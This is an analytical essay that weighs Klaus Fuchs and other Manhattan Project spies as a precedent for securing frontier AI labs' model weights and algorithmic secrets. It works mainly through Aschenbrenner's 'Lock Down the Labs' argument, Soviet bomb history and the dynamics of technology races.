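# The Klaus Fuchs precedent in arguments for securing frontier AI labs

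## What the argument says and who makes it

The Klaus Fuchs precedent is a historical analogy used in debates about how companies should protect advanced AI. During the Second World War, Soviet spies took the design of the plutonium bomb out of the Manhattan Project, a state programme with guards, censors and background checks. Some writers infer that private companies with ordinary corporate security will lose their AI secrets in the same way unless they get the kind of protection states give to weapons work.

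Klaus Fuchs was a theoretical physicist and German Communist who fled to England after the Nazis came to power. He began nuclear weapons research there, told a German Communist Party leader that he had information Soviet intelligence might want, and kept spying after Britain sent him to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study from a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ranks Fuchs and Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, as its two most important spies. The Soviet Union received the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction, from two separate spies and copied it for its first bomb. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after returning to Britain.

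In the AI case, the targets are frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. The two main things worth stealing from them are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A thief may also need to know the model's architecture and have some skill in machine learning. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, lead author of a 2024 report on weight security from the research organisation RAND, calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights oneself. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. A thief who takes them still has to train a model, but can reuse them for every later one.

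Fuchs passed on designs and technical data, which are more like algorithmic secrets than model weights, since weights are closer to a finished weapon. His case therefore bears more directly on the loss of algorithmic secrets than on the loss of weights, although people who cite nuclear history in this debate often don't distinguish between the two.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

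1. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, a state programme under wartime secrecy.
2. What they took shortened the Soviet path to a bomb.
3. Frontier AI labs hold secrets of similar weight behind weaker protection.
4. A rival that stole those secrets could close the gap with the leader.
5. State-level security, meaning protection that can withstand a capable government's full effort to steal something, would cut theft enough to justify its cost.

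Premises 1 and 2 are historical, so archival evidence can settle them or at least narrow the dispute. Premises 3 and 4 are about AI and are partly forecasts, because the secrets that would matter as much as a bomb design may belong to systems that nobody has built yet. Premise 5 is about policy, and assessing it requires estimating costs as well as threats.

The Fuchs case mainly supports premise 3. If guards, censors and the FBI could not stop Fuchs, a company that relies on staff badges and a cloud login should expect to do worse. But the case is also a problem for premise 5, because a government at war ran the programme from which he leaked the implosion design. Anyone who uses Fuchs to argue for state-level security has to explain why a modern state would do better than the wartime one did, or argue that security which eventually fails is still worth having for the delay it causes.

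### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

The best-known argument for state-level security at AI labs comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios (2024) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that by the time the series appeared, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

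Aschenbrenner first made the security case inside OpenAI. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released alongside the essays, he describes an internal memo that called the company's security egregiously insufficient against foreign theft of weights and key secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to board members and received a formal warning for it. OpenAI later fired him and told employees that he had leaked information. By his account, the company also told him that it fired him instead of warning him again because of the earlier warning over the memo. He has a grievance against OpenAI, and his investment firm does well if AGI arrives on his schedule, but neither fact makes him wrong about how the labs stored their secrets, which he had seen for himself.

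"Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, treats weights and algorithmic secrets as separate problems with different deadlines. He argues that weights become critical only late in AI's development, and that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have done little for China without the algorithmic secrets behind it. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival far behind could run many copies of it to automate its own research and wipe out the American lead within months.

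He argues that algorithmic secrets need that level of protection years earlier, because labs were already working out the methods that AGI would depend on. He also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. A lab that kept two years of such progress to itself would have the equivalent of ten times its rival's computing power, and after four years a hundred times. He estimates that American export controls on AI chips raise costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. On those figures, a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

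The rest of his argument concerns what he calls the data wall. Labs were running out of text to train on, and he expected further progress to need a new approach, probably a mixture of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and data generated by the models themselves. A country without that approach would be stuck however many chips it had, and once a country had stolen it, the theft could not be undone.

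As evidence that protection was weak, he reports that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that outsiders could pick up research ideas at San Francisco parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected lab, had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale that went up to 4. He also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading American labs' research every night. The DeepMind rating is stronger evidence than Andreessen's assumption, since a company has little reason to understate its own security.

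Aschenbrenner therefore predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gives the essays' publication date as 4 June 2024, so the window closed in June 2026. Elsewhere in the chapter, he wrote less firmly that without better security the labs "may well" supply China with the breakthroughs. Both versions are hard to check because a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret.

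Finally, he argues that only a government can supply the protection. He thinks companies could resist ordinary economic espionage by copying the habits of secretive trading firms, which keep their secrets for years even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He also guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. But he doubts that any company could hold out once China made theft its first priority. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably still get the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. Governments can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and their agencies know things about state hacking that companies do not.

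Premise 5 rests largely on that expert's estimate, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how it was reached. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect. His list of past espionage includes the theft from the US government of 22 million security clearance files, which a vetting system depends on.

### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner's main historical example dates from 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed. Physicists knew by then that a chain reaction in natural uranium would need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. That autumn Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, made new measurements on graphite which suggested that it would work. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard begged him to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but he agreed not to publish after further appeals from Szilard and their colleague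 George Pegram.

Early in 1941 Walther Bothe measured the same property at Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published result from Fermi to check against, so they did not catch the error. They turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed" their bomb effort. Speaking to Patel, he made the weaker claim that it was a key reason for the failure.

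Aschenbrenner draws on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a general history, and cites no specialist on the German project. The story depends on three claims. German physicists would have seen Fermi's figure if it had been published and believed it over Bothe's, Bothe's error was the decisive reason they chose heavy water, and that choice caused the programme to fail. Szilard's success in silencing Fermi establishes none of these claims. The anecdote is best taken as Aschenbrenner's account of the German failure, the causes of which still need to be shown.

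In the interview, Patel put a dilemma to Aschenbrenner. If the next breakthrough is simple enough to write on a napkin, Chinese researchers will soon find it themselves, and if it depends on the intuitions of a few gifted people, there is nothing to copy down. Aschenbrenner answered that there are layers: a basic idea that anyone could pass on quickly, many details that matter a great deal, and large-scale engineering skill that China would work out for itself. Patel asked why China could work out the engineering but not the idea. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and told the graphite story. The story partly answers the question, because it describes a capable rival missing something that looks obvious in hindsight, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

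Fuchs does not come up in that conversation, which lasts about four and a half hours. He is also absent from "Lock Down the Labs", "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project", the chapters of Situational Awareness on security, the race with China and a government takeover of AI development. Its *V. Parting Thoughts* cites James Chadwick, the British physicist who realised in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and that "everybody would think about" the ideas behind it "before long". If Chadwick was right, secrecy could do little more than delay others from developing the bomb.

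Aschenbrenner and Patel still come close to the subject of the atomic spies several times. To convey what losing the weights would mean, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, but he does not mention the real theft from there. He also recommends a memoir by a defector from Soviet military intelligence. Patel comes closer with a story he heard from Rhodes, that Lavrentiy Beria, head of Stalin's secret police, ordered Soviet scientists to build the American bomb even though they believed they could design a better one. Patel argues that rivals tend to arrive at the same inventions at about the same time, so a theft may gain them little. Aschenbrenner replies that two years "makes all the difference" and that even six months would matter. Patel later says that "you can't just recruit a Manhattan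 Project engineer", and Aschenbrenner does not challenge the remark, although Soviet intelligence had recruited at least two of the project's physicists.

The choice of precedent matters because Aschenbrenner presents graphite as a case where secrecy worked, while Fuchs is a case where it failed. The two also involve different kinds of leak. Fermi held back a result that he would otherwise have published in a journal, and the remedy was to stop publishing, which Aschenbrenner says the leading AI labs have already done. Fuchs was a trusted colleague, and catching someone like him takes counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, rather than limits on publication. One of the threats Aschenbrenner describes, an employee who knows the secrets and is offered $100 million by a Chinese lab, looks much more like the Fuchs case than the graphite one.

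### Who draws lessons from the atomic spies

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines the espionage directly and is more cautious than the five premises suggest. It accepts the first premise and qualifies the second, concluding that espionage most likely sped up the Soviet bomb but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. It acknowledges that a small gain in speed may still have mattered strategically.

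Its conclusion about AI is conditional. Simple, abstract ideas are easiest for a spy to carry, so theft matters most if progress depends on theoretical breakthroughs. It matters less if the scaling hypothesis is right, meaning that existing techniques will produce transformative AI once the networks are large enough. In that case, there may be no algorithmic counterpart to the implosion design for a spy to take. Aschenbrenner believes both in scaling and in the need for a new breakthrough, which is why the data wall matters so much to his case. Without the data wall, the algorithmic secrets he describes would still save a rival money, but they would no longer be essential.

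The study also gives a reason to oppose espionage that does not depend on wanting any particular country to win. On one model of technological races, a leader with a comfortable lead can put more effort into safety. Spies shrink the lead and make the competitors more hostile to each other, and both effects raise the risk of an accident. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about safety when he contrasts a lead of one or two years with one of a month or two, though he also wants to keep the United States ahead of China. The study adds two drawbacks of guarding against espionage that he does not discuss. Secrecy can make AI systems more opaque and so more dangerous, and countermeasures may backfire if they drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

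Other calls for stronger protection use nuclear comparisons without mentioning the atomic spies. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares AI labs to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" and argues that companies cannot defend themselves alone against a determined state, but doubts that a full Manhattan Project for AI is necessary. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) takes Los Alamos as its model of secrecy, citing separated working groups, monitored communications and FBI checks on a workforce that reached nearly 129,000 across the whole Manhattan Project. It warns that insiders are the part of any secure project most likely to leak. Its example is Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, rather than Fuchs or Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos.

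## How Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and what they gained

### Fuchs's career as a spy

British officials had a report that Klaus Fuchs was a Communist seven years before he began work on the bomb. He had joined the Party as a student because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to stand up to Hitler. He fled Germany in 1933 after being warned that the Gestapo was about to arrest him, and the next year Britain received word of his Party membership from the German police. In a lecture at the University of Oxford, the physicist Frank Close said that the letter recording this is the first item in the 25 volumes that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, kept on Fuchs.

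In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Nazi Germany, hired Fuchs to assist his work at the University of Birmingham on enriching uranium for a bomb, and took him into his home. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, dates Fuchs's security clearance to that year. Close thinks Fuchs also started spying in 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Churchill declared Stalin an ally. The National Archives' catalogue entry for his MI5 prosecution file, *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, gives 1942. Fuchs met a Soviet agent, Ursula Kuczynski, in Banbury. Close matched one handover, in July 1943, to a week when Peierls wrote to a colleague that Fuchs was on holiday.

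At the end of 1943 Fuchs went to New York with the British team joining the Manhattan Project, and the Americans accepted the clearance Britain had given him. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos. He passed papers to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. The historian Alex Wellerstein explained in *Why spy?* (2015) that an inconspicuous go-between was safer than a direct meeting because the authorities watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials. Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos for a year after the war, then became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research establishment. He kept spying there until early 1949.

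Fuchs came under suspicion because of Venona, an American programme to decrypt wartime Soviet cables. In August 1949 codebreakers read enough to learn that a source codenamed Rest was a British scientist who had worked in New York. Only Peierls and Fuchs fitted that description. Most accounts credit the Americans with this breakthrough, but Close mainly credits GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency. William Skardon of MI5 then interviewed Fuchs several times. He told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and let him think he could keep his job if he confessed.

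Fuchs at first denied everything, but on 27 January 1950 he dictated a confession, part of which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. He described giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb as "the worst I have done". Police arrested him in February, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The conviction rested entirely on his confession, and he might well have gone free if he had stayed silent, because the investigation had found no evidence that a court could use.

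### Where security could have stopped him

By Close's count, officials vetted Fuchs four times: when he joined Peierls, when he left for America, when he moved to Los Alamos and when he went to Harwell. Each time they disregarded the 1934 letter because its information came from the Gestapo, which was hardly a fair source on an anti-Nazi refugee. But at least one British officer took Fuchs's politics seriously enough to want them kept from an ally. BBC News quotes a Major Garrett, who wrote in 1944 that it would not be "desirable to mention his proclivities" to the American authorities.

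The best chance to stop Fuchs was during his transfer to America, before he had seen any work on implosion. The usual precautions did little once he was at Los Alamos. Security officers there listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein points out that they caught no spies. Compartmentalisation, which limits workers to the information their jobs require, could not keep the bomb's theory from Fuchs because his job was to work on it. The Venona decrypts did lead to him, but only in August 1949, about six months after his last handover and shortly before the Soviet test.

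Removing Fuchs would not have saved the implosion design in any case. Ted Hall gave it to the Soviet Union too.

### The other spies

Hall was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He reported on implosion and on methods of separating uranium isotopes. Decrypted cables identified him after the war, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The American government would not reveal that it could read Soviet messages, so it let him go.

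David Greenglass, also at Los Alamos, supplied a piece of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on 162 micrograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and data about the Chalk River reactor. Russell McNutt handed over plant designs for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also lists an unidentified source of plutonium data.

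George Koval and Oscar Seborer both ended up in the Soviet Union, where distrust of them limited their usefulness. Seborer, who had worked at Los Alamos, defected in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015. It is less clear what the two men had passed on. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes were still waiting for the US government to declassify files on Seborer's work.

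The spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material in total, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. They made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's staff, or fewer than 130 people. Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton, estimates that the most useful material came to about 1,000 pages.

Most of the spies acted out of political conviction. Spying could bring decades in prison or execution, so money alone was a poor reason to do it. Fuchs eventually accepted payment, but told his courier that he did so to prove his loyalty. The KGB liked to pay even its willing spies, because a person who had taken money found it harder to stop or confess. Relatives also helped Greenglass and Seborer, and Fuchs's sister put him in touch with Gold several times. Political conviction explains Gold less well. Wellerstein describes him as a man hungry for approval, who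 worked hard for his Soviet handlers because they praised him and later told the FBI everything because he wanted the agents to like him.

### Why security failed

Premise 1 of the argument therefore holds, and the spies got in despite a large security effort. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014), citing a declassified official history, reports that counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people, as well as about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage. A secret army report from December 1945 concluded that no other secret war development had been so drastically guarded, according to a New York Times article reposted in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014). The army report also showed how little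 the government had understood that its Soviet ally was trying to steal the bomb.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* presents Wellerstein's explanation, which starts with the three aims of the project's secrecy. The first was to keep the Axis powers from spying, and the second was to keep allies such as the Soviet Union from spying. The third was to hide the project from Congress and the public and to stop its own scientists from seeing the whole of it. Security achieved the first and third aims but not the second.

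General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off funding, or put him through hostile investigations after the war. He later told Congress that his security force had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal staff. Such a system could prevent gossip and still miss a physicist who was a discreet spy and otherwise followed the rules. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, also shared responsibility for catching spies.

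Even with a better-organised security service, the project would have had too few physicists to choose from. Many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the project needed them because Germany might get the bomb first. Turning away everyone with left-wing connections would have slowed the work. Peierls, for example, said that Fuchs was quick and useful, and hired him for those qualities.

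### What the stolen design was worth

The simplest atomic bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is very hard to separate from natural uranium, whereas reactors can make plutonium from the common isotope, uranium-238. But some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, and in a gun-type bomb they would start the reaction too early, blowing the pieces apart before most of the material had reacted. Implosion avoids this by squeezing a plutonium core very fast.

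Soviet physicists did not know about the problem with a plutonium gun, because they had no plutonium to test. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, a history of the Soviet programme, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* that the information Fuchs sent about it was "totally new to them". Gordin, speaking at the Carnegie Council in 2010, called the warning crucial.

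Gordin and Holloway differ on how much detail the spies passed on. Gordin said that Fuchs and Hall gave only the basic idea, with no scales or formulas. But Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's book, describes a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. Holloway's version fits better with what happened next. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was close to a copy of the American one, which its designers could hardly have made from a basic idea alone. The chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told Holloway that he and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had chosen the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

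A second spy's confirmation of the bomb design mattered almost as much as the design itself. Beria, the secret police chief, who also ran the bomb project from late 1944, suspected the intelligence was a trap to make the Soviet Union waste money. When a British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, nobody acted on it for about a year. Two spies describing the same design made deception less likely, which was important to scientists who thought they might be shot if the test failed.

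### How much time it saved

Holloway's book gives the usual estimate that, without espionage, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The first American test took place in July 1945, so the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years. It actually lasted about four, so by this estimate espionage shortened it by two or three years, or 33 to 43 percent.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's estimate a subjective guess, but one that deserves some weight because he knew the programme so well. His evidence on uranium lends it some support. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so a gun-type uranium bomb could not have come much earlier, unless Kurchatov, lacking a plutonium design, had put more into enrichment. Kurchatov's physicists would have discovered that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium only after making some,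 and would then have had to invent implosion themselves.

Gordin doubts that the spies saved the Soviets any time. Beria had their information checked repeatedly and set up separate laboratories to do it. The documents were incomplete, often out of date and in English, and only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see them. Kurchatov had to present stolen results as his own suggestions to his colleagues, who came to admire his intuition. Gordin grants that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty", since the Soviet scientists at least knew which approach could work.

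Despite his doubt, he does not propose another date. In a reply to reviewers, printed in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues' *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (2011), he says he avoids reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists redid all the work and because most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium.

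Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and the people who used the intelligence valued it. Kurchatov told a senior official that it had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the research. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists were furious and published the record of their own work. They still admitted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Premise 2 is therefore probably right. The intelligence more likely saved one to three years than no time at all, but nobody has shown the figure precisely.

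In 1948 Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union details of an early, unproven American scheme for a hydrogen bomb, but these were worth far less than his plans for the atomic bomb, which had already worked. Soviet leaders set up two groups of physicists and showed the hydrogen bomb material to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, devised the layered design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. Los Alamos eventually abandoned the scheme that Fuchs had described.

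### The Smyth Report and the uranium shortage

Some of what the Soviet Union learned was public. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway, and that one approved account would stop thousands of former employees from deciding for themselves what to disclose. According to Gordin, the report could include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years.

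Even the general information in the Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the bomb project, could save a rival a year or two. It showed how large the effort had to be and which methods of separating isotopes were worth trying. The Soviet authorities translated it and gave it to thousands of engineers and workers who had no access to Fuchs's material. Spies filled in some of the details that the report's editors had deliberately left out. Any estimate of what espionage contributed has to separate it from what the Soviets learned from the report, and the surviving records are not good enough to do this cleanly.

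The publication ban that Aschenbrenner credits with misleading the Germans about graphite also alerted a Soviet scientist. During the war, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

A shortage of uranium held the Soviet programme back most. Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, as Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where theirs would come from. Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone brought their first experimental reactor forward by a year. Larger deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of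 them finding or mining uranium.

The uranium shortage made the stolen design more valuable. Low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, but enriching uranium from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Fuchs and Hall showed the Soviet Union how to use plutonium in a bomb, which weakened the American attempt to control the supply of uranium.

### The link to the Korean War

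*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the timing of the Soviet bomb affected the Korean War. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out. The invasion came ten months after the Soviet test, so with even a one-year delay, Stalin would have had to decide before he had the bomb.

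Gordin also sees the test as a major motive for the attack, though he warns that the case remains unclear without North Korean archives. By his account, Stalin knew when he approved the war that the test had used up his only bomb. Holloway's evidence suggests that the test did not make Stalin feel secure. Other things had also changed by 1950, most importantly the Communist victory in China. The bomb may have tipped the decision, but that falls well short of showing that the spies caused the war.

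Fuchs probably influenced Soviet policy more directly by reporting how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. These were too few to threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union with defeat, and Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

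## What a thief would gain from an AI lab

### Bomb designs, weights and algorithmic secrets

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, but the Soviets still had to make their own plutonium, which took years of mining and reactor building. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would skip the equivalent stage, because the lab has already done the training.

The thief would still need chips to run the model, and the number of chips would limit how many copies could run at once. Aschenbrenner doubts this limit would offer much protection. When Patel suggested that what matters is whether a country can run something like 100 million AI researchers, Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a third of the leader's computing power could run 33 million, which he thought might be enough to develop new biological weapons.

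Stolen weights also go out of date when the leader trains a better model, and they don't include instructions for training a successor. The exception is the case Aschenbrenner fears most, in which the stolen model can do the research itself.

A thief who steals algorithmic secrets, like one who steals the implosion design, no longer has to find a method but must still do the industrial work, which takes chips and electricity for AI as it took uranium for the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on chips may depend on keeping methods secret, as American control of uranium did, because better methods let a rival do more with the chips it has.

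Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could overcome the material shortage. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He also noted that in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has.

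Premise 3 requires AI secrets to matter about as much as a bomb design. Aschenbrenner thinks they will matter more. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to the 20- to 30-year lead in military technology that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. But the coalition's weapons were already in the field, whereas a country with a superintelligent model would still have to design, test and manufacture new ones. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do that work very quickly, though he concedes that nobody knows what limits or frictions would slow it down. This half of premise 3 depends far more on his forecast than on Fuchs's career.

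### What a lead in algorithms is worth

At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a lead of *n* years is worth 10 to the power of *n*/2, so a three-year lead equals about 32 times as much computing power. Because the yearly rate compounds, a modest error in it makes a large difference to the answer:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | One-year lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
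|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.2-fold (Aschenbrenner) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If methods improved only twofold a year, a two-year lead would be a fourfold advantage, little more than the threefold cost that Aschenbrenner attributes to American chip controls. He considers his own figure a minimum because it leaves out "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has.

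The calculation also assumes that the rival is two years behind. If the two sides instead start level and the rival's own researchers advance half as fast as the leader's, the rival will be one year behind after two years. The leader's advantage will then be a factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

Chips matter as well. A leader with five times as many chips and methods ten times as efficient has a fiftyfold advantage, and a rival that stole all the methods would reduce it to fivefold. The theft would be very valuable, but premise 4 requires it to close the gap, which it would not do unless the rival could also get the chips. If the leader then kept improving its methods and the rival could not, the leader's methods would be about three times as efficient as the stolen ones within a year. To keep up with the leader's methods, the rival would need a source who stayed in place, as Fuchs did for about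 seven years.

### Whether a rival could use the secrets, or do without them

Some critics doubt that stolen methods would be much use, because much of what makes a lab good is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students pick it up by watching their adviser's face as they pitch ideas. A rival could seek this knowledge by bringing over the researchers themselves, but the Soviet Union did not trust Koval and Seborer enough to make good use of them.

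A modern company can acquire tacit knowledge more easily by openly offering people jobs, which the Soviet Union could not do with the staff at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model, offering them senior positions, though he heard this only from friends.

In a footnote, he answers the objection mainly by dividing the knowledge into two layers. The lower layer is the engineering skill needed for very large training runs. He accepts that this skill is tacit but thinks Chinese labs already have it. The upper layer is the recipe, which includes the model's architecture and the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. He argues that someone could explain the recipe in an hour-long call, and that a competent team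 could add most of the improvements to its existing methods one at a time.

The Soviet case partly supports Aschenbrenner. Holloway thought Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen information because they were already so advanced. But Aschenbrenner's answer covers only recipes a lab has already found. Finding new ones takes research taste, and a rival without it would have to keep stealing.

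The espionage study limits the objection that there may be few recipes worth taking if the scaling hypothesis is right. Even then, a spy could save a rival a good deal of trial and error. A rival trying to reproduce a large training run would want to know what data the leader used, how the lab processed it and how it assembled the computing power. The writer Gwern Branwen, a strong believer in scaling, warns imitators not to underestimate "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". The atomic spies delivered about 10,000 pages, enough to hold plenty of that sort of detail.

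Patel's argument about parallel invention implies that a rival might not need the secrets. His examples were the light bulb, which several people invented at about the same time, and Beria's insistence on copying the American bomb. If the Beria story is accurate, Soviet physicists could make progress without the American design. But a capable rival might steal secrets anyway. Stalin wanted to follow the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

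The value of a stolen method therefore depends on how long the rival would take to find it by itself. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a secret that a rival would rediscover within six months is worth about as much as multiplying its computing power by 1.8, which is less than the effect he assigns to the chip controls. Patel doubted that the American lead would be as long as two years. Aschenbrenner replied that it would be if the labs were locked down, because the United States has much better scientists. He added that once AI does the research, a year might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one, a gap he put at perhaps 100,000-fold. With progress that fast, even a secret that lasted six months would be worth a great deal. But this faster rate is a guess, whereas the earlier estimate used a rate taken from past progress.

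### Whether a shorter lead is dangerous

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead makes AI safer. He writes that a leader two years ahead could pause for six months at the most dangerous stage or devote much of its computing power to safety research, but a leader two months ahead would have to keep racing. He would also use a long lead to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

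Ted Hall defended the opposite view. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the KGB's wartime record of his explanation that the Soviet Union should keep up with work on the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In 1995, after the US government had published the decrypted cables that identified him, he suggested that the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviet Union had not had its own.

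Hall admitted that such talk was "purely hypothetical", and he had every reason to justify his spying. The Soviet bomb may also have made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea. But Hall's argument points to the danger of what a country might do with a weapon that no other country can counter, which Aschenbrenner mostly doesn't discuss when that country is the United States.

A long lead might give the leading country time for safety work, but it could also provoke other countries into war. Aschenbrenner's own predictions make that danger harder to dismiss. He expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could use them. A government that believed this about its rival would have good reason to act first, and he told Patel that China might become desperate enough to attack an American data centre.

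*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises two mathematical models of technology races that also reach different conclusions about close races. In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that risk is highest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects and are almost level. In a more complex model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a close race is sometimes safer. A competitor far behind a hated rival may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance of winning, while one that is nearly level can hope to win without taking such extreme risks.

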